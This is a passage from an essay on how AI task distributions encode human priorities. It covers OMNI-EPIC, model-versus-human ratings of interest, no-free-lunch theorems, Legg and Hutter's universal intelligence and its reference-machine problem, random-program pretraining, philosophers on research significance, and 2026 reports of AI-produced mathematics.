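OMNI's tasks all took place in existing worlds. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), Faldor, Cully and colleagues extended the method so that language models also write the world, the reward and the test of success, as Python code for a physics simulator. The system keeps an archive of tasks that its robot has learned or failed. It gives a language model a few similar tasks from the archive and asks it to suggest a new one that is interesting and learnable. It then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it seems uninteresting.

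The system started with three task descriptions, none involving moving objects, and moved on to kicking balls at moving targets, delivering objects and operating buttons and levers. In one run with actual training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected only one task. When the robot failed on ground with obstacles, the system proposed a course with fewer obstacles.

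Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had no instruction to be interesting and no second check. They placed each task on a grid, and the full system's tasks filled significantly more cells. The full system also generated more tasks that the robot eventually learned, that were neither too easy nor too hard, and that a language model judged interesting. The last criterion gives an advantage to a system that uses a language model's judgment to select tasks. In a study of the system, fifty people judged whether the robot had completed its tasks, not whether the tasks were interesting.

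The grid count avoids this circularity. But the version without a standard of interest still used a language model to invent its tasks, so human writing influenced both versions. The comparison measures the effect of explicitly asking for interesting tasks, which is only part of the human influence on the system.

### Do models and people find the same things interesting?

Both OMNI systems rest on the assumption that language models have learned what humans find interesting. Mishra and colleagues tested this assumption in mathematics, where other researchers already use models' judgements to filter machine-written problems on a large scale. They recruited 63 people online, who each rated ten problems for interest and difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the problems came from American school competitions or were variants of them. Twelve language models rated the same problems many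 times.

The researchers compared average ratings using R², the share of the variation in one set of ratings that another set explains. R² was between 0.48 and 0.78 when they compared the models' averages with the human averages, and 0.72 when they compared two random halves of the human group. So the best models predicted the average person's interest about as well as other people did. However, the set had only 18 problems, and one of them, 28 + 13, was included because it was dull. Agreement on that problem may have raised the scores.

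The models did less well at reproducing how much people differ. The researchers measured this with the Wasserstein distance. For groups of equal size, this is the smallest average amount by which one group's ratings would have to change to match the other's. If three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80 and a model rates it 50 every time, the averages are identical but the distance is (30 + 0 + 30) / 3 = 20. When the human group was split in half, the two halves' ratings were 9.5 apart on average. The ratings from Mistral 7B, a small model, were 12.4 from the human ratings, and GPT-5's were 21.2 from them. A generator that relied on GPT-5 might therefore neglect problems that a minority of people would find fascinating. Pooling Mistral 7B's ratings with those of two other Mistral models and OpenAI's o3 reduced the distance to 9.1.

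The models' ratings of interest also closely followed their ratings of difficulty. The R² between the two was about 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models, compared with an average of 0.47 for individual people. A task generator that relied on such a model to judge interest could favour hard problems while appearing to select interesting ones.

The result most relevant to OMNI concerns problems written by language models. After the researchers removed the invalid ones, people rated the rest around 60 out of 100 on average. Even the model that agreed best with these ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 (an R² of about 0.11), which was not statistically significant. Models seem to judge human-written problems much better than machine-written ones, and an automatic generator produces only machine-written ones. The study used competition problems and models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models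 may do better, and judgements about research problems could be quite different.

### Does the observer have to be human?

The disagreement between people raises the question of whose interest should count. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) answers it by defining open-endedness relative to a particular observer. A system is *open-ended* for that observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to them.

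The observer tries to predict each new product from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting product number T after studying the first t products. The system is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is a still later product T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if studying more of the sequence always helps:

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)], whenever t < t′ < T

A good series of mathematics textbooks is both novel and learnable for a while. Someone who stopped after the second book would find the ninth harder to predict than the fifth, but could predict the ninth better after reading the eighth. A television showing random dots fails on novelty, because its pictures get no less predictable once the observer has learned the odds. If it keeps switching to unrelated new patterns, it fails on learnability.

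The definition doesn't mention interest, but Hughes and colleagues explain that interest enters through the observer's choice of ℓ, because ℓ determines which errors count. Suppose two observers study a stream of medical cases. One counts only errors in predicting brain scans, and the other also counts errors about diet. The first observer learns nothing new from the woman with scurvy, because her scans explained nothing, but the second learns a good deal.

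Hughes and colleagues formally allow the observer to be anything that makes predictions, so that the definition covers biological evolution and systems that exceed human abilities. A system could remain open-ended to a machine with a better memory than ours long after people could no longer follow it. But Hughes and colleagues call humans the "pre-eminent" class of observers for AI research, because the aim is to produce things valuable to people, and people need to understand what they oversee.

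A machine observer still depends on a human choice, because somebody has to give it its ℓ or a method for finding one. The choice of world also matters. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for people, but they say its moves are novel and learnable to us largely because people invented the game. They expect POET to run out of novelty once its walkers can cross every terrain it can build. AdA, an agent trained in a space of 25 billion task variants, began to level off after about a month.

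### What a human filter gains and loses

In a field as broad as mathematics, an unguided generator may lose itself in what Hughes and colleagues call "obscure theorems". A human filter keeps the output useful, but may also discard important problems that people have overlooked. How bad this is depends on how the filter treats such problems. Here is an invented case with 100,000 candidate tasks:

| Kind of task | Candidates | Passed by the filter |
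|---|---|---|
| Already recognised as interesting | 1,000 | 900 |
| Important but overlooked | 10 | 1 |
| Trivial | 98,990 | about 990 |

Someone who reads every task that passes the filter will find one overlooked problem in about 1,900 tasks. Without the filter, all ten overlooked problems are available, but the reader has to go through 10,000 tasks for each one. So a filter can make overlooked problems easier to find even if it rejects nine out of ten of them. If it passes them only 1% of the time, as often as it passes trivial tasks, the reader has to go through about 18,900 tasks for each one and would do better without the filter. A human filter helps people find overlooked problems as long as it passes them more often than it passes the average candidate.

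There is some reason to expect a filter based on human judgement to accept interesting tasks that people would not have invented, because people can often recognise a good idea they would not have had. This suggests using human judgement only in the filter, not in the generator, whereas OMNI-EPIC uses language models for both. The weak agreement about machine-written problems and the mistake over synonyms are reasons not to rely on this too heavily, since recognition can fail when a task is unlike anything people usually consider.

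Faldor and colleagues are more hopeful about the language model itself. They suggest it could generalise well beyond human data by drawing on a growing archive of its own discoveries. They have not tested this, and the archive contains only tasks that passed earlier judgements.

Biological evolution is the best evidence that a process can work without a human standard of interest. For billions of years it kept producing new problems and new solutions, including trees with high leaves and giraffes that could reach them, with nothing to judge which were interesting. It also produced the people whose sense of interest OMNI uses. Its main disadvantage as a model for AI, as Faldor and colleagues mention, is the enormous amount of computation it required. A model of human interest is attractive largely because it makes the search so much shorter, so a developer with vastly more computing power,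 or a better measure of novelty, would need it less.

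## Is there a neutral way to choose tasks?

OMNI uses a language model to favour tasks that people would find interesting. A developer who distrusts such judgements might try to favour no task over any other, most simply by giving every possible problem the same weight. A group of mathematical results, the *no-free-lunch theorems*, shows why that does not work.

### Giving every problem the same weight

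Suppose vitamin C has cured one patient with bleeding gums, and three programs have to predict whether it will cure the next two. Each program earns a point for every correct prediction.

| What happens to the next two patients | Program that predicts two cures | Program that predicts two failures | Program that predicts a cure, then a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both recover | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first recovers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
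| Only the second recovers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither recovers | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average, with equal weights | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average, with 70% on "both recover" and 10% on each of the others | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With equal weights, the three programs do equally well. Knowing about the earlier cure doesn't help, because all four outcomes remain as likely as before. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states more generally that every algorithm has the same average performance across all possible optimisation problems. It resolves the apparent paradox by saying that intelligence suits only the problems that occur in worlds with regularities. In the example, the program that expects the cure to work again does best once the weights favour such worlds.

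One objection is that equal weights are themselves an odd choice, since nobody believes that all conceivable worlds are equally likely. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) therefore separates the theorems that depend on a weighting from those that do not. One result that needs no weighting is that every learner fails on some tasks on which other learners succeed. This result is harder to avoid but also less damaging, since a learner could fail on some tasks and still do well on nearly all the tasks anyone will ever meet.

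Training can teach a system something useful about new cases only if the task distribution favours some regularities over others. The developer therefore has to choose which regularities to favour, and that choice would be neutral only if it didn't favour anyone's concerns.

### A weighting by simplicity

The best-known candidate comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who set out to define intelligence for any possible machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they score an agent on every environment that a computer could simulate. Because there are infinitely many of these, equal weights are impossible. Any positive weight, however small, would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight instead:

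Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over all environments μ

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and one with a 13-bit program gets 1/8,192. Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight.

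Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. People regard 10 as the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

The measure does not weight a goal by whether humans would approve of it. The reward is part of the environment, so the sum includes every goal that a program can specify. In one version of the barn, the robot earns a point whenever the animal is well, and in another, whenever the animal is ill. The two programs would have almost the same length, so the two goals would get almost the same weight. In this respect, the definition is "non-anthropocentric", as Legg and Veness (2011) call it in *An Approximation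 of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a motivation for the formula. Using the weights to choose tasks raises another problem. Simplicity may be a good guide to which explanation is true, but it doesn't follow that simple environments matter more. A realistic hospital takes a far longer program than noughts and crosses, and even a difference of 1,000 bits would make the hospital's weight smaller by a factor with 302 digits. This doesn't count against Legg and Hutter's definition, because they wanted to measure intelligence, not rank problems by importance. But a developer who used their weights to choose tasks would train a system almost entirely on very simple puzzles.

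### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a *reference machine*, which is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). There are many such machines, and an environment with a short program on one may need a longer program on another.

The *invariance theorem* limits the difference. Any universal machine V can imitate any other universal machine U if it first receives a translation program. A description that works on U therefore works on V too, at the cost of adding the translator. The same is true in the other direction, so for some constant c,

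|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

The constant depends on the two machines but not on x, so it hardly matters for a large object. If the shortest description of a film takes a billion bits, 20 more make no practical difference.

But the weights are powers of two, so adding a constant to K multiplies the weight. Suppose Go and a simulated clinic both take 100 bits on machine U, while on machine V Go still takes 100 but the clinic takes 80. The two tasks have equal weight on U, but on V the clinic has 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight of Go. If Go also took 20 more bits on V, the ratio would be about a trillion. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text, and a translator between two real programming languages usually takes thousands of bits.

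For a system that only makes predictions, a millionfold change in the weights it gives to possible explanations is fairly harmless. *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction, bases these weights on the length of each explanation's program. Each mistake lets it discard the explanations that predicted wrongly, which held at least half of the remaining weight. A true explanation that starts with a millionth of its former weight can therefore recover after about 20 extra mistakes.

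An agent that acts can't rely on this, because it doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted differently. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this fact to construct some very bad reference machines. The paper studies AIXI, an idealised agent that uses the weights as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. By definition, AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure when AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

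One of these constructions makes AIXI dogmatic. It starts with any fixed policy, such as doing nothing, and gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but pays no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Let ε be the small relative weight of all the ordinary possibilities. Departing from the policy is then worth at most

ε / (1 + ε)

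With ε = 0.01, that is about 0.0099 out of a maximum of 1. If the agent expects a reward of 0.3 from the policy, it will keep following it. The threat may be imaginary, but the agent never discovers this because it never disobeys.

Leike and Hutter showed that the machine can be chosen so that an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also showed that an AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum when the test uses another. They conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective". Making the agent explore more reduces its dependence on the machine, but some of this exploration would be extremely harmful or dangerous.

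### Are natural machines similar enough?

Defenders of the measure can reply that nobody would use such machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple, and thought natural choices of machine would rank simple agents in much the same order.

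"Natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller looked for a distribution over machines based on how easily they can simulate one another, but no stable distribution of that kind exists. Another suggestion is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard machine. Short translators may not provide much protection either, since with ε = 0.01 the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to simulate an ordinary one.

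The appeal to natural machines is more convincing for comparing agents than for choosing tasks. An agent's score adds up results from a huge number of environments, so many of the differences between two sensible machines could cancel out, but this can't happen with the weight of a single task. Even a natural choice of programming language can favor some ideas over others, as Lisp did by making some mathematical ideas easy for AM to find.

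*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes to settle the choice of language by giving the machine access to all known languages and letting its programs download existing information with short commands. This is a sensible description of how people make predictions now, since nobody starts from nothing. As a way of choosing tasks, however, it would make simplicity depend on what people have already recorded. A short command could describe a disease that has an encyclopaedia article, but a disease that nobody had written about would need a long program. Problems would therefore get low weights because people had overlooked them.

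### Training on random programs

Legg and Hutter's weights cannot be calculated exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for everything. But a computer can approximate this kind of weighting by running random programs. If a coin toss sets each bit, a particular 10-bit program turns up on average once in 1,024 tries and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million. Each short program therefore turns up more often than each longer one, without anyone selecting their output.

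In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the output of such programs one symbol at a time. They then tested the networks on 15 tasks outside this training, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, showed a small increase in accuracy. This was transfer from data that contained no human text, though the tests were simple.

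The researchers still had to make several choices. They built their own reference machine, BrainPhoque, with seven instructions for moving along a row of memory cells, changing the numbers in them, repeating steps and writing results. They limited each program to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. They gave the machine an alphabet of 17 symbols because the test tasks used 17. They also replaced the fair coin with a distribution that produced "interesting" programs 137 times as often.

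Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, changing the odds in this way keeps the method universal, since every program can still occur. They show that the new odds are equivalent to fair coin tosses on a different universal machine, so preferring certain programs is equivalent to choosing a different reference machine. They say they want to use this freedom to produce more "human-aligned outputs", because their machines do not necessarily give human tasks a high probability.

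Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, found clearer transfer to human writing. He passed random characters through neural networks with random weights, which made the text partly predictable, and repeated the process to add more structure. After training on about 20 million of these sequences, a model could predict characters from Wikipedia, a German book and computer code better than a simple statistical method that uses up to five preceding characters. Larger models did better on these real texts.

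When Bloem trained such a model further on Wikipedia or on the code of the Linux operating system, it reached roughly its final accuracy about a million examples sooner than a model that started from scratch. This comparison leaves out the 20 million artificial examples the first model had already trained on, which would be worth the extra training only if many later tasks could share them. Both models ended up with similar accuracy, so the main benefit was speed.

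The model did worse on simpler material, and on most of the artificial datasets it did not beat the statistical method. For example, it failed to master a pattern of six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse order, which a very short program can produce. Bloem accepts that "universal" slightly overstates what he achieved. The random networks were LSTMs, a design developed for sequences, and he suggests that their built-in tendencies may suit natural language. He also tuned the settings on data that included parts of Wikipedia, so human material could influence the method even though the model did not train on it.

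Later work changed both the source of the data and how it is selected. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) have one network propose programs for a universal Turing machine while another learns to predict the programs' output. Both networks start with random weights, and neither trains on natural data. Even so, the predictor's error on several kinds of natural data falls predictably as self-play uses more computing power. This is probably the strongest evidence so far that a system can learn something useful about human data from a source with very little human content.

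*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes training a language model first on patterns from grids of cells, whose values change according to small neural networks, and then on ordinary text. The first stage improved the model's predictions by up to 6% and made later training up to 1.6 times as fast. It also worked better than a first stage that used web text. But the researchers sampled the automata from "selected complexity regions", so they still had to decide how complicated the patterns should be.

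It is unclear why such training helps. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) finds two possible explanations in earlier work. The artificial data may resemble the eventual task, or it may make the model a better learner in general. If resemblance explains the benefit, people who want useful models will keep choosing generators that resemble human material. If the model becomes a better learner in general, they would be freer to ignore the eventual task. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) finds that different kinds of artificial data improve different algorithmic skills, so the choice of generator has some effect.

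These experiments measure how well models predict or perform on tests, not what they treat as worth attention. Bloem points out that a model trained only on his data cannot contain social biases from human data. For the same reason, it has no information about scurvy. Once it trains on human text to learn about scurvy, it can also pick up human patterns of attention.

### Openly choosing a human range of tasks

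François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks it is a mistake to try to avoid a human standard. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given what it already knew and how much it practiced. Someone has to specify the range, and Chollet argues that only a human range gives a meaningful comparison with human intelligence.

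He uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that people are not universally intelligent either. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. The two problems look almost identical to a mathematician, but only the first resembles something that people and their ancestors needed to do.

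Even within a human range of tasks, measured difficulty can depend on the choice of programming language. Chollet expresses the difficulty of a task as one program length divided by another, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) objects that the result depends heavily on the language used to write the programs. If the lengths are 10 and 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.10, but a language that adds 20 bits to both raises it to 0.25. This is a problem with the formula, and the case for a human range can be made without that formula.

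Chollet's argument is strong when applied to measurement, because a test that gave equal credit for every computable skill would be a poor measure of whether a machine could do what people do. But it doesn't follow that every training set must have a human range of tasks, or that one such range is as good as another. Chess, filing expense reports and diagnosing malnutrition are all human tasks, and a developer who accepts Chollet's view still has to decide how much weight to give each.

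### Values, maps and significance

Philosophers and social scientists discussed how scholars choose questions long before anyone trained an AI system. In a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science, Max Weber, a founder of sociology, argued that reality is endlessly detailed and that scholars can study only a small part of it. They choose that part because it bears on values that they or their culture hold, a relationship he called *value-relevance*.

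Weber thought that answers could be valid for everyone even when particular interests guided the choice of question. A historian may study a famine because she cares about hunger, but a reader who doesn't care should still accept her harvest figures if they are correct. Similarly, running a repaired function in Python can give a result that everyone should accept, even though the decision to train an AI system on repairing functions reflects particular interests. Weber was writing about the study of society and culture, so extending his view to mathematics or physics requires a further argument.

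The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that no question is significant independently of all interests. He compares science to map-making. A map of an underground railway shows the order of the stations and leaves out the hills, while a geologist's map of the same city shows the rocks. Each map can be accurate or inaccurate, regardless of what its readers want. But there is no ideal map that shows everything important, because what a map should include depends on what people want to do with it.

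If Kitcher is right, premise 2 can't contrast human priorities with importance as such, but it can still contrast the attention problems actually get with the attention they would get under Kitcher's ideal. That ideal is a research agenda that people with different perspectives would support after learning about one another's needs and what research could achieve. Actual attention can fall far short of it. The specialists who saw the woman with scurvy wanted her to recover, and they would have considered her diet at once if they had known that it mattered. So we can call a problem overlooked without claiming that it would matter even if nobody cared about it.

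Realists about importance reject Kitcher's starting point and hold that some problems matter regardless of what anyone cares about. Derek Parfit, for example, argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, even someone who doesn't want to avoid it. On a view like his, the suffering of the animal in the barn could matter even if everyone who knew about it were indifferent and would stay indifferent however much they reflected.

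This example is harder for Kitcher than the scurvy case, because better information would not change anybody's priorities. His defenders could count the animal's own interest in not suffering, but then they would have to explain why it should affect a research agenda that people choose. Realists must instead explain how anyone could identify what really matters without relying on human judgement, since people who disagree about the importance of animal suffering cannot settle the matter by measurement.

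Even if realism is true, it does not provide a neutral way to choose tasks. It implies that some ways of weighting tasks are better than others, and the best one would strongly favour the problems that matter most. A developer who believed this would try to find the correct priorities and would have no reason to want a task distribution that had no priorities.

### Partial to something other than people

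The no-free-lunch theorems support the claim that every useful choice of tasks favours something, but that something need not be a human concern. A weighting by program length favours short programs. Long before there were any people, biological evolution favoured whatever helped organisms to reproduce.

A person can also be responsible for a choice without putting a human priority into it. Grau-Moya and colleagues designed BrainPhoque mainly to make sampling easier and ensure that every program was valid. Its seven instructions affect which patterns are common, but presumably nobody chose the instructions for that reason. The placement of the coin at the end of each CoinRun level was a similar case. For random programs, then, premise 1 holds because people chose the machine, but premise 2 is much weaker because the resulting tasks reflect few human priorities.

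Researchers who use random data still apply human standards. They test their models on text, code and arithmetic, adjust their methods to do better on such tests, and in one case hope to make the programs more relevant to people. They do this because they want useful models, though the theorems don't require it. A laboratory that didn't care about usefulness could let random programs run without these adjustments.

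The resulting system would inherit very few human priorities, but there would be no particular reason to expect it to notice what people have missed. Among the patterns that short programs can produce, a disease that doctors overlook is no more prominent than one they recognise, and both are far rarer than repeating strings of digits.

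## Can a system trained on chosen tasks find problems its trainers overlooked?

Random programs are unlikely to produce tasks about diseases that doctors miss. Training on human tasks may be a better way to reach such problems, because a system could learn to reason well and then question the list of tasks it started from. If so, premise 3 would describe only where a system's attention begins. The argument has three steps:

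1. Training on chosen tasks produces general reasoning.
2. General reasoning can address the question of what matters.
3. A capable system can therefore correct the priorities it started with.

### The human precedent

Something like this seems to have happened to humans, whose curiosity presumably evolved because it helped them survive but led some of them to number theory. That shows that interests can move far from whatever produced them, but not that they improve. Asteroids are a better example of correction, because people used abilities that evolved for other purposes to discover a danger their ancestors never suspected. An asteroid big enough to threaten civilisation hits the Earth so rarely that natural selection could hardly have prepared anyone to worry about it. In 1980, Luis Alvarez, Walter Alvarez and two colleagues found unusual amounts of iridium in a thin layer of ancient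 clay, and proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. By 1998, NASA had taken on the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide.

Natural selection differs from AI training in one important respect. It acts through surviving offspring, so most of what a person thinks about in an afternoon is never scored, whereas reinforcement learning scores every attempt. If a model repairing leap-year code stops to ask whether anyone needs the calendar program, the question takes time and earns no reward, so training will tend to remove the habit. This pressure ends when training does, but by then the model may rarely ask such questions.

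### Reasoning about what matters

There is good evidence that models can reason about problems whose answers are not in any training set. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI described it as a general-purpose model not trained specifically for mathematics. It is less clear how much of this ability came from chosen tasks, because such models also learn from human text.

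Ranking problems by importance requires reasoning too, and some of it is ordinary arithmetic. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, often break the value of extra funding into three factors:

benefit per extra dollar = (benefit per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more funding) × (% more funding per extra dollar)

The factors measure how large, how tractable and how neglected a problem is. In an invented example, disease A causes the loss of 100,000 years of healthy life annually and receives $500 million for research, while disease B causes the loss of 20,000 years and receives $1 million. For both, 1% more funding solves 0.02% of the problem. An extra $10,000 raises the funding for A by 0.002% and saves 0.04 healthy years annually. The same money raises the funding for B by 1% and saves 4 healthy years, or 100 times as much.

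A language model could repeat this calculation for thousands of diseases, using published figures that nobody had compared. It might well identify a disease its trainers had never thought about.

### Where the standard comes from

The model would still be using a human standard, because it learned from people's writing, or from tasks they graded, that years of healthy life are worth counting. A defender of premise 4 can therefore reply that the model also inherited the means of correction.

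A system that inherits its standards from its trainers can still use them to find problems the trainers neglected. The specialists who missed scurvy, for example, fell short by their own standard. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, replacing one plank while standing on the others. A model could treat inherited priorities in the same way, judging one by the others. It might argue that people who object to cruelty to dogs have no consistent reason to ignore the sick animal in the barn.

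This method works only when two standards conflict, or when a standard conflicts with the facts. If every human standard ignored something, the model would have nothing to argue from. Missing facts are probably a more common obstacle. A disease that nobody has identified has no entry in the funding figures, so the formula can't rank it. People discovered the danger from asteroids partly by analysing clay. To make a similar discovery, a model would need instruments, or people willing to take measurements for it.

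The last step of the argument also assumes that a system able to correct its priorities will do so. A model can easily compare the two diseases when asked, but it may not do so unprompted. That depends on what is salient to it between tasks, and a direct way to investigate this is to give a model no task and see what it does.

### Agents without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider gave language-model agents a persistent memory and let them run continuously without a task. He did 18 runs using six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. Some agents carried out projects over many cycles, some studied their own thinking, and others theorised about their own nature. Which of these patterns an agent followed depended strongly on the model, and some models followed the same one in every run.

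Human text is a serious confound in this experiment, because people have written a great deal of fiction and philosophy about machines that wonder what they are, and a language model left alone can imitate it. The companies also train their models to behave as assistants, which might explain why models trained on much the same text behave differently. The experiment can't separate these influences, and neither can the unprompted queries that Yu and colleagues collected. The three patterns also describe only how the agents spent their time and don't measure whether the agents found anything important.

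For a stricter test, researchers could train a model only on text from before 1980 and ask it which medical questions deserved more attention. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium was often responsible. If the model suggested looking for an infection in ulcer patients more readily than the medical journals of the time did, that would be evidence for the objection. The researchers would have to keep later text out of the training data. They would also have to count the model's bad suggestions, because a long enough list would include ulcers by luck.

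### Who chooses research problems in 2026

AI companies already use their models heavily for research, but much more to carry it out than to decide what to pursue. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". People direct this system and give it clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would occupy an experienced researcher for several days. OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

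The company also sorted its coding agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This is weak evidence by itself, because choosing a project takes one sentence and carrying it out takes perhaps a hundred thousand words of code. The direct statement about priorities is more informative, although it is self-reported. The arrangement may not last, because the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 would also generate research questions, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*.

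Mathematics is a good place to look for machine-chosen problems because mathematical questions can be studied without a laboratory. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI had expanded its tests when the model's scores on existing benchmarks could hardly rise further. According to *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, by the Czech broadcaster ČT24, OpenAI built the new test sets from unsolved problems in the most difficult areas of mathematical research.

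People then made a further selection. The manuscripts are the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The company has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes, so outsiders cannot easily compare the 4,000 chosen with the rest of mathematics.

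Rivalry influenced some of the choices. OpenAI says it tried its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of computing power in the attempt.

The model's methods seem less tied to human habit than its subjects. One manuscript concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer explain in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the question had stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions by a certain type of formula. The model's proof does not need such a definition. If it is correct, the model found a way around an obstacle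 that had stopped people, much as AlphaZero found moves that grandmasters had not considered. But the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which were still unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

Those two results suggest a limited way for a system to reach new problems, since it may have to solve an unfamiliar question to answer an assigned one. The robot had a similar reason to treat the animal blocking its corridor. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten proofs, so it is often impossible to tell whether the model chose an intermediate result itself or OpenAI had asked for it.

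### Sixty-eight favourites

Epoch AI documents its choice of problems more fully. Its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark uses questions that Erdős posed or studied. He sent problems to mathematicians all over the world and often attached prize money, according to Quanta Magazine. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom began cataloguing Erdős's problems in 2023 and had listed 1,217 by the time of the announcement, of which 652 were unsolved. Epoch AI asked Bloom for his favourites among these, and he picked 68.

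Bloom wanted the most difficult and interesting problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. Epoch AI calls this approach "highly subjective" and warns that Erdős's interests covered only part of mathematics. The benchmark's problems therefore reflect both Erdős's interests and Bloom's judgment.

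Progress was still fast. In the first official runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems and four other models solved none. By 29 October, 17 had been solved, and Epoch AI credits many of these solutions to OpenAI's October release. Within two months, the models became much better at answering Bloom's questions, which had not changed.

A related benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, draws on more people's tastes. Working mathematicians propose questions, and an editorial board rates how notable they are. The benchmark includes only problems whose solutions a computer can verify, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. The pilot set leans towards combinatorics and number theory because its builders found the most checkable problems there, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Ease of checking therefore affects which questions a model gets, even among those that interest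 mathematicians.

This evidence covers what companies and benchmark builders do. It doesn't show whether models would choose problems well if people let them, because an evaluation with set questions gives a model no chance to propose its own. Setting famous open problems may also hinder the discovery of new ones. Hindustan Times reports that 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that this practice could close lines of inquiry too early, without producing new techniques or questions. Mathematicians often come across new problems while they are stuck on old ones, so they may find fewer if a machine solves the old problem in three hours.

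### Does AI narrow the range of science?

Outside mathematics, the best-known evidence concerns scientists who use AI as a tool. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those whose authors had used AI. Another program placed papers on similar subjects close together in an abstract space, so the researchers could measure how widely a group of papers spread out.

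Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research as a whole covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics and was associated with 22% less engagement between scientists.

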